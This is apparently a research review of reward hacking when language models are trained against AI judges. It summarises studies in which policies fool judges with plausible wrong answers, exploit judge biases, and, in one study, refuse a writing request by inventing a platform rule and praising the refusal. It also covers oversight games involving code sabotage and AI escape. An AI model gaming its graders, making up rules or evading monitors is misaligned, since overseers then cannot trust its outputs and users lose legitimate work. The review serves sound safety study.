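Requiring all three judges to agree also rejects more correct answers. If each judge independently accepts 90% of right answers, all three accept only 73%. A majority vote would accept 97% of them but also 10.4% of wrong answers, even if the judges' errors were fully independent.

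Using models from different companies on a panel of judges should make their errors less alike, and it prevents any one model's self-preference from deciding the result. But Goel and colleagues found that even models from different companies made more similar errors as their accuracy rose. They warn that this could weaken panels, although they did not test any. Developers can check a panel by giving it wrong answers to questions with an answer key and counting how often all the judges accept them.

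### Changes of style and changes of meaning

The tests for order and length check whether a judge ignores things that should not matter, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass them all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must also change its verdict when the quality it is supposed to measure changes. This is a test of construct validity, which is whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure.

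They tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, as follows:

1. A model makes a small edit to a claim. Some edits change only the style, for example the formatting, the level of formality or the order of clauses. Others make the claim too broad ("some" becomes "all") or too certain (removing "may").
2. A model from another family checks that the edit changed only what it was meant to change.
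3. Three people decide whether the edited sentence claims more than the evidence supports, without knowing which sentence is the edited one. The researchers drop any type of edit on which people agree less than 75% of the time.
4. Judges from other model families grade the claims, and the researchers turn the grades into verdicts using a cut-off.

This gives two scores, one for how often the verdict stays the same after a change of style and one for how often it changes after a change of meaning. Both are necessary because a judge that never changes its verdict scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while a judge that reacts to every edit gets the opposite scores.

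On average, seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of style edits but changed them after only 31.9% of edits to the meaning. Changing the formatting altered 2.9% of verdicts, changing the formality altered 5.3%, and changing the clause order altered 8.4%. These figures are low partly because the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that it would ignore at least 90% of style edits. The comparison is still informative because the judges missed most changes of meaning at the same cut-offs. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught the most, at 56%.

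The judges caught 44.5% of edits that strengthened a word such as "some", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". All seven, each from a different company, were better at noticing broader claims than more certain ones, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. A panel of these judges would share the weakness. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest judges may do better. The experiment covered only one kind of quality, and it can't show whether the judges ignore length, because the researchers dropped the edits that padded sentences after people disagreed about whether the padding changed the meaning.

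The same researchers tested whether standard benchmarks would expose a judge that relies on style. They trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs were right on 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, 62.4% of both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% of RM-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge can therefore gain points on some of these tests by favouring the right style. The researchers could not tell whether the programs succeeded on MT-Bench because people prefer certain styles or because better answers tend to look different. Someone who knows what a judge favours can also write answers that score well without being good.

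Attempts to remove such clues can create new ones. RewardBench limits the length of the preferred answers so that a judge cannot succeed just by choosing the longer one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench instead presents each pair in three styles, which tests a judge on the same difference in content with and without the help of style. Its labels were the hardest to predict from surface features.

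## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy an AI judge?

A model trained to satisfy an AI judge can earn much higher scores without giving better answers. Training makes the answers that the judge accepts more common, including wrong ones, so the judge's error rate on a fixed test can understate how often it will be wrong later in training. In one set of experiments, mistaken rejections also led models to stop answering a whole kind of question.

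Most of the evidence comes from 2026 preprints that mainly test small open models, mostly on maths or short factual questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar failures in commercial work, where a program kept rewriting prompts to raise the scores a frontier model gave and ended up exploiting that model's errors.

### How training finds a judge's errors

Suppose a judge accepts every wrong answer with a tidy layout and rejects all other wrong answers, and 10% of a policy's wrong answers have that layout. On a fixed set of the policy's answers, the judge's false-positive rate stays at 10%. In training, tidy wrong answers earn as much reward as right ones, so the policy writes more of them. Once half of its wrong answers are tidy, the false-positive rate is 50%, although the judge has not changed.

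*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this effect changes with the size of the reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used those to select answers or to train a policy.

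As optimisation continued, the true score first rose and then fell. When a small reward model picked the best of *n* answers, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the policy normally writes, and α and β depend on the reward model. The square of d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the best of *n* answers, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the true score to 0.75.

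Luck explains part of this. If a score is the sum of an answer's quality and some independent noise, the top-scoring answers tend to have favourable noise. When noise and quality vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average. But this would only make the true score rise more slowly than the measured one. The true score eventually fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors aren't such simple noise or that something else contributes.

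Larger reward models led to higher true scores. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but did not exploit the reward model more. The researchers compared only two policy sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### Higher scores with the same accuracy

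Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this with a judge that reads answers and decides whether they are correct. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it also served as its own judge. Each round of training ran as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 school maths problems.
2. The judge sees each problem and answer, but not the correct solution, and accepts or rejects the answer.
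3. Where the judge accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, the two form a preference pair.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on these pairs.

Zhou suppressed the policy's written reasoning, so it returned little more than a final answer with a short justification. This kept its accuracy low on problems that the same model can usually solve. A program compared the final answers with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

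After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers to 1,319 new problems, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient. Training on the judge's verdicts therefore very likely caused the inflated scores.

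The pass rate depends on three quantities. A correct answer passes at the judge's true-positive rate and a wrong answer passes at its false-positive rate, so

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

In one of Zhou's runs, the true-positive rate was 0.96 throughout, while the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. With an accuracy of 0.20, the pass rate before training was

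0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.192 + 0.520 ≈ 0.71

and after training it was

0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.192 + 0.728 = 0.92

The whole increase comes from wrong answers. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see an improvement of 21 points.

The judge was the same model as the policy, so it could have become more lenient during training. Zhou ruled this out by having the original model judge answers from before and after training. The original model also accepted many more of the wrong answers from after training than from before. These later answers were shorter and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong.

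Larger models that judged themselves also had this problem. In a smaller test on 128 problems, the judge's pass rate exceeded accuracy by 64 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 53 points for one with 14 billion. However, the effect does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy did not change significantly in any run.

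### Why larger judges and a panel accepted the same errors

If a policy has learned the quirks of one judge, another judge should catch its errors. Zhou tested this by giving the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges not used in its training. The panel in the last row accepted an answer only if the Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Right answers accepted, after training |
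|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

The larger Qwen judges were better, but even the largest accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers. Llama accepted fewer, mainly because it was stricter with all answers, and it also rejected about a third of the right ones. The panel accepted 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. These figures come from one run. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training.

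Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown an answer mostly assesses how plausible it looks, and that different models find the same things plausible. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge accepts more of them. Models' tendency to share errors on fixed tests fits this account. But shared errors explain only a small part of the panel's failure. If the three judges' verdicts on wrong answers had been independent, all three would still have accepted

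0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 47%

of them, compared with the 55% that they did accept. The panel failed mostly because training had made each of its members much less reliable.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, again with no gain in accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Rewarding the policy for satisfying three judges at once seems to have pushed it towards errors that judges in general accept.

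These results are limited evidence about stronger judges because each judge had at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less) for its scores and explanation, too few to work through a hard problem at length. The larger judges also only assessed finished answers, whereas *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trains policies against judges of different strengths.

### Why accurate policies are less exposed

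A policy can deceive a judge only with wrong answers, so the difference between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Subtracting accuracy from the formula for the pass rate gives

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The first term is at most 1 − accuracy and the second can only lower the difference, so the difference can't exceed 1 − accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.21, that limit is 0.79, and Zhou measured 0.74. When the same model could write out its reasoning, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, so the limit was 0.16, and the difference after training was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the policy was already right 89% of the time, and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

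Judges can still miss many of an accurate policy's errors. In the test with written reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers by then. A developer also has most to gain from training on problems that the policy often gets wrong, where a judge's errors can inflate the score most.

### Making the judge answer first

Having a judge solve the problem itself can reduce how many wrong answers it accepts, depending on how it is told to do so. When Zhou instructed the judge to work out the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

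Under this rule, a judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. With the first instruction, the false-positive rate was ten times that limit, so the policy's answer must have influenced the solution the judge presented as its own.

The comparison used only 128 problems. On all 1,319, Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When this setup provided the reward in three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy did not become noticeably more accurate.

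The remedy worked so well partly because Zhou's experiment used a judge that was much better at the problems than the policy. The judge could solve 93% of them, so it could produce mostly correct reference answers itself. The policy was the same model, but it got only 20% right because it could not reason in writing. In practice, developers may need feedback on problems that the judge can't solve either.

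Zhou tested selection by an AI judge on programming problems, without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected one that it accepted, if there was one. When the same model was the judge, the share of selected programs it accepted was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. Making the judge commit to its own solution first raised the difference to 64 points, because its solutions were mostly wrong. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the same requirement reduced the difference from 38 to 23 points. Requiring a solution first also needs final answers that can be compared exactly, so the method does not extend directly to essays or advice.

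### Which flaw does a policy exploit first?

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy can exploit only those it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether developers can predict before training which flaw a policy will exploit first. Unlike Zhou's judges, the judges in this study had the correct answer to compare with, but most still accepted some answers that contained no mathematical work. The study covered 14 known kinds of such answers.

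They expected a flaw to spread according to how many mistaken rewards it earns at the start, which they call its exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. Flaw A appears in 4% of them and the judge accepts it half the time, which produces about 5.1 mistaken rewards per step. Flaw B appears in only 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, which produces about 1.2. Training should therefore reinforce flaw A first, even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer with flaw B.

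Lyu and colleagues did 36 training runs with seven judges, and in 12 of them the policy came to exploit a flaw. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. For six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of these simpler measures gave different predictions. They recorded the predictions in advance, and the predictions based on exposure were right every time.

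Exposure predicts only the first flaw. In several runs, another flaw, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it. Once nearly all of a policy's answers contain the first flaw, answers that the judge accepts even more often have an advantage, as long as the policy still occasionally produces them.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of eight, the weight given to an accepted answer is

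√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it accepts two answers, q is 0.25 and each accepted answer has a weight of 1.62. If it accepts six, the weight is only 0.54. A mistaken reward therefore changes the policy about three times as much when few of the other answers succeed. This agrees with Zhou's finding that policies are most exposed on problems they often get wrong, although the reason here lies in the training algorithm.

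A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge had been further trained to check maths answers. It was more accurate than the original model (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original. The extra training had made the judge much more likely to accept certain empty answers, which ordinary accuracy tests hardly cover.

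The main weakness of this experiment is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws. The original policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced one of the 14 kinds of flaw in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so they trained it on examples containing the flaws before reinforcement learning began. Policies without this training did not exploit any of the flaws within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which of several known flaws spreads first, but not how often such flaws arise naturally. A larger policy might also discover others.

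### Flaws that accompany good answers

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the judge's scores. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and medical questions. A larger Qwen model graded each answer against a rubric, and the researchers added 0.5 points whenever the answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, blessings, and praise of the answer itself. Because the researchers knew the score without the bonus, they could see when training began to increase the bonus at the expense of the task.

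This happened in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. In the other two, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn about the bonus, an explanation that fits Lyu and colleagues' results.

The policy exploited a feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers contain the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and the policy took 478 and 460 steps to exploit it. Three features with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 took 68 to 116 steps. This is probably because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever features they contain. There were only six cases, but they suggest that the biases a policy exploits soonest may be hard to notice at first, because answers with the favoured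 feature are often good.

The bonus for self-praise also made the policy less capable. Training without it raised the score on a test of instruction following from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with it lowered the score to 23.7. On medical questions, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus and fell to 36.1 with it.

### Exploiting the judge and exploiting the rubric

A policy trained on a rubric can raise its score without improving, either by satisfying the judge without meeting the criteria or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways they do not cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with one model as judge, then had three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, grade the same answers against the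 same rubrics.

A criterion that the judge had just begun to mark as met counted as an error if all three stronger models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, errors on medical questions rose from 39% of these newly met criteria early in training to 65% at the end, so a smaller share of the apparent progress was real as training continued. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the error share stayed between 15% and 21%.

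The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, such as giving a drug's dose when the criterion also asked for its side effects. They also gave credit for claims that an answer implied but didn't state, and for answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

The weaker judge's score gave no sign of when to stop training, because it was still rising at the end. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. If these probabilities stop rising, the policy has probably stopped learning to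 meet the criteria. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' score.

A more accurate judge does not help when the rubric is incomplete. After a policy was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger models preferred its answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

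The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one for making no false claims. A long answer with all nine facts and several false claims scores 9 out of 10, while a short answer with six facts and no errors scores 7. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or misleading.

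Mahmoud and colleagues have not shown that patients or doctors would find the trained policy worse. The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, which have biases. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end, but this doesn't settle the question, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards responses for what they include.

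### When a judge rejects correct answers

The experiments above concern judges that reward wrong or poor answers. A judge can also reject correct answers, and Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that this can do lasting damage. In 814 runs, they trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%.

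With ordinary settings, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to admit ignorance. The researchers therefore raised the confidence required to accept an answer, in the strictest case until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that level, one judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because its confidence was 96%, below the 98% cut-off.

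Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 750 questions. It correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other capitals of former states it had known, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

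To confirm the cause, they changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. In a version that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the model refused 5% of the former-capital questions when all 12 verdicts were positive and 90% when all were negative. A developer could easily miss such a loss. Models trained with equally strict but random rejections withheld about as many answers they knew overall, but their refusals were spread across different kinds of question.

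A panel did not solve this problem either, because the judges rejected many of the same answers. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the models then refused to answer questions about at least 85% of the former capitals they had known.

Verdicts on individual answers had much less effect on new questions. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to other questions. The judge's knowledge also made little difference on new questions, where training with the answer key or a much stronger model as judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training without such knowledge.

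This seems to conflict with Zhou's experiment, in which the policy misled the judge on new problems. The most likely explanation is that Zhou's policy learned a convincing way of presenting wrong answers rather than particular wrong answers. Yue and Vance found that the effects of rewarding an answer's form do carry over. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded length, the model also gave longer answers to new questions.

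Since the judge's knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried training without a judge or an answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, Yue and Vance rewarded the model for giving that answer. Otherwise, they rewarded it only for saying "I don't know". On average, the trained models did as well on new questions as models trained with the answer key, and they refused to answer only about 10% of the questions about former capitals whose answers they had known. The method depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B was often confidently wrong, and it scored 3.4 points out of 100 lower than when it was trained with the answer key.

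## Does a stronger judge or an added critic prevent reward hacking?

Neither has reliably prevented reward hacking. Policies generally exploit better judges later or less severely, but they still exploit them. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, training a critic alongside the policy kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. However, the researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because otherwise it exploited the judge too.

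### Is it the judge's ability or the gap that matters?

One explanation for reward hacking is that it depends only on the judge. If the judge accepts many wrong answers, the policy has many errors to exploit, however capable the policy is. The other explanation is that reward hacking depends on the gap in capability between the policy and the judge, because a much more capable policy can make mistakes that the judge can't recognise.

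The two accounts imply different outcomes if judges and policies improve at the same rate. If how badly a policy can exploit a judge depends on the judge's own ability, training will become safer. If it depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's, training will be no safer than before, and judges would have to improve faster than policies to make training safer.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each model has two Elo ratings for each game, one as guard and one as opponent, and

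P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The ratings depend on general ability, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They model the rating as flat until a language model is capable enough to play at all, then rising in a straight line as general ability increases, then flat again once better play is impossible.

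The guard's chance of winning depends on the slopes of these lines as well as the gap in general ability. Suppose a guard's rating rises by 1 point for each point of general ability and an opponent's by only 0.5, and the two are evenly matched at a general ability of 1,000. A guard at 1,000 facing an opponent at 1,400 is 200 rating points behind and wins 24% of the time. If both gain another 400 points of general ability, the gap stays the same, but their ratings are now equal and the guard wins half the time. If the slopes are reversed, the same gain lowers the guard's chance from 9% to 3%.

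Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games. In Debate, where a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, where a guard inspects programs for hidden sabotage, the saboteurs gained more from general ability than the guards did, mainly because they wrote working sabotage more often, not because they hid it better. The other two games were Mafia, in which players look for a secret enemy among them, and Wargames, in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

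The researchers also estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each have a 64% chance of both succeeding. When the last model in the chain was 400 points above the trusted model in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% expected from picking a side at random.

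The researchers did not run the chains, so these estimates come from lines fitted to single games. The games also involve no training. A policy in training gets thousands of attempts to learn one judge's errors, so a small gap could matter more, or the judge's particular weaknesses could matter most.

### A test with twelve combinations of policy and judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang compared the two accounts in training runs. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems, using rewards from judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed without reasoning first whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward depended on the judge's confidence that it was.

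Before training, Wang measured each judge's discrimination, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Wang then measured the depth of hacking:

depth = (later false-positive rate − initial false-positive rate) / (1 − initial false-positive rate)

A depth of 0 means the judge accepts the same share of wrong answers as at the start, and a depth of 1 means it accepts all of them. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% later. The rate rose by 59.5 points out of a possible 73.5, which is a depth of about 0.8.

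The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the test problems before training.

| Judge | Discrimination before training | Depth of hacking | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
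| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |

Policies exploited the larger judge less deeply in every family. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between discrimination and hacking depth was −0.69, where −1 would mean that better discrimination always went with shallower hacking. The margin of error is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14.

Across model families, size alone poorly predicts how deeply a policy exploits a judge, since the depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Discrimination doesn't fully explain the depth either, since the policy exploited Qwen2.5 3B more deeply than Llama 3.1 8B even though their discrimination was almost the same. None of these models was specially trained as a judge, so the correlation may not hold for models that are. Lyu and colleagues' specially trained judge was more accurate than the original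 model but still easier to exploit.

Even the best judge accepted fluent solutions that contained simple mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

No judge made the policies clearly better at maths. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any stage in any of the 12 combinations, and it fell with weaker judges. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have been unable to learn much from such short training with any reward.

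### Why twelve combinations cannot settle the dispute

Two comparisons that Wang planned in advance count against the gap account. In one, the smaller policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead over its policy, so the gap account predicts that it would resist hacking for at least as long. But its policy reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other pair.

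The full set of results is less decisive because of how Wang calculates the gap:

gap = logit(judge's discrimination) − logit(policy's accuracy)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. For the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. The second term has two values, one for each policy, so ranking judges of the same policy by gap gives the same order as ranking them by discrimination. Only differences between the two policies can therefore distinguish between the accounts.

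The gap's correlation with depth was −0.30, weaker than the −0.69 for discrimination, but the margin of error for the difference reaches zero. The combinations also reuse judges and policies, so they provide less information than 12 independent tests.

Wang hardly tested the case that matters most for the gap account, a policy much more capable than its judge. Only one judge, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems (58.5% against 61%). The policy reached a depth of 0.98 with this judge, but depth was already 0.97 with the comparison judge, so there was almost no room for a larger effect. Independent replication would also be valuable because an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

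### What reasoning judges changed

Wang's judges had to answer immediately, which may have made them easier to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason with judges that don't, using general requests such as writing tasks. They treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard. The experiment ran as follows:

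1. The large judge scored answers from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores. Judges without reasoning learned only the scores. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the large judge's written reasoning, then practised predicting its scores.
3. The smaller judges provided the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.
4. The large judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests at different stages of training.

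Policies exploited all the judges without reasoning, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies earned nearly perfect scores from the judge used in training, but their scores from the large judge eventually fell. With larger training judges, the fall came later and from a higher peak, but it still happened.

With reasoning judges, the large judge's scores kept rising. The next table compares this outcome with each judge's agreement with the large judge on a fixed test. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

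| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large judge | Large judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | eventually fell |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | eventually fell |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning without imitating the large judge | 86.0 | eventually fell |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning after imitating the large judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning after imitating the large judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

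Agreement with the large judge on fixed answers did not predict how well a judge worked in training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed least but produced a policy that the large judge scored highly, while the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed most and failed to do so. Longer reasoning also helped, as reward hacking was more severe with judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring than with judges that wrote about 980.

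Despite the rising scores, when Liu and colleagues read the answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the large judge too. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade writing text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected.

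The trick still worked on the large judge after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy, a small model, above Gemini 2.5.

These results suggest that a reasoning judge had learned to evaluate answers as the large judge does, including its blind spots, so a policy that found those blind spots could fool both. The scores show closer imitation of the large judge, but they can't show that the answers are better by any independent standard. The results also show that it is risky to use one strong AI judge to check a policy trained against another.

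### Debate before training

A developer can also keep the same judge and add a critic to help it. In debate, one model proposes or defends an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. A critic as capable as the policy may be able to point out errors that a weaker judge would miss, so the judge only has to check the objection.

In early experiments, debate helped judges more when they could see less of the relevant information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two experiments from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the passage, so they supplied evidence as well as arguments. Kenton and colleagues gave judges more of the relevant information and found smaller benefits or none on tasks such as maths, coding and logic.

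Both experiments used debate to improve a judge's verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters, and reported that this made judges more accurate. The debaters argued over two given answers to each question about a passage, and had to defend the wrong one half the time. The result shows that training can make debates more informative, but it doesn't show that debate teaches a policy to write better answers.

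### How debate training works

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that directly at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. A training step runs as follows:

1. The policy reasons privately about a problem, then writes a solution that the others can see.
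2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as critic. It reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
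5. The researchers update the model on its attempts in both roles.

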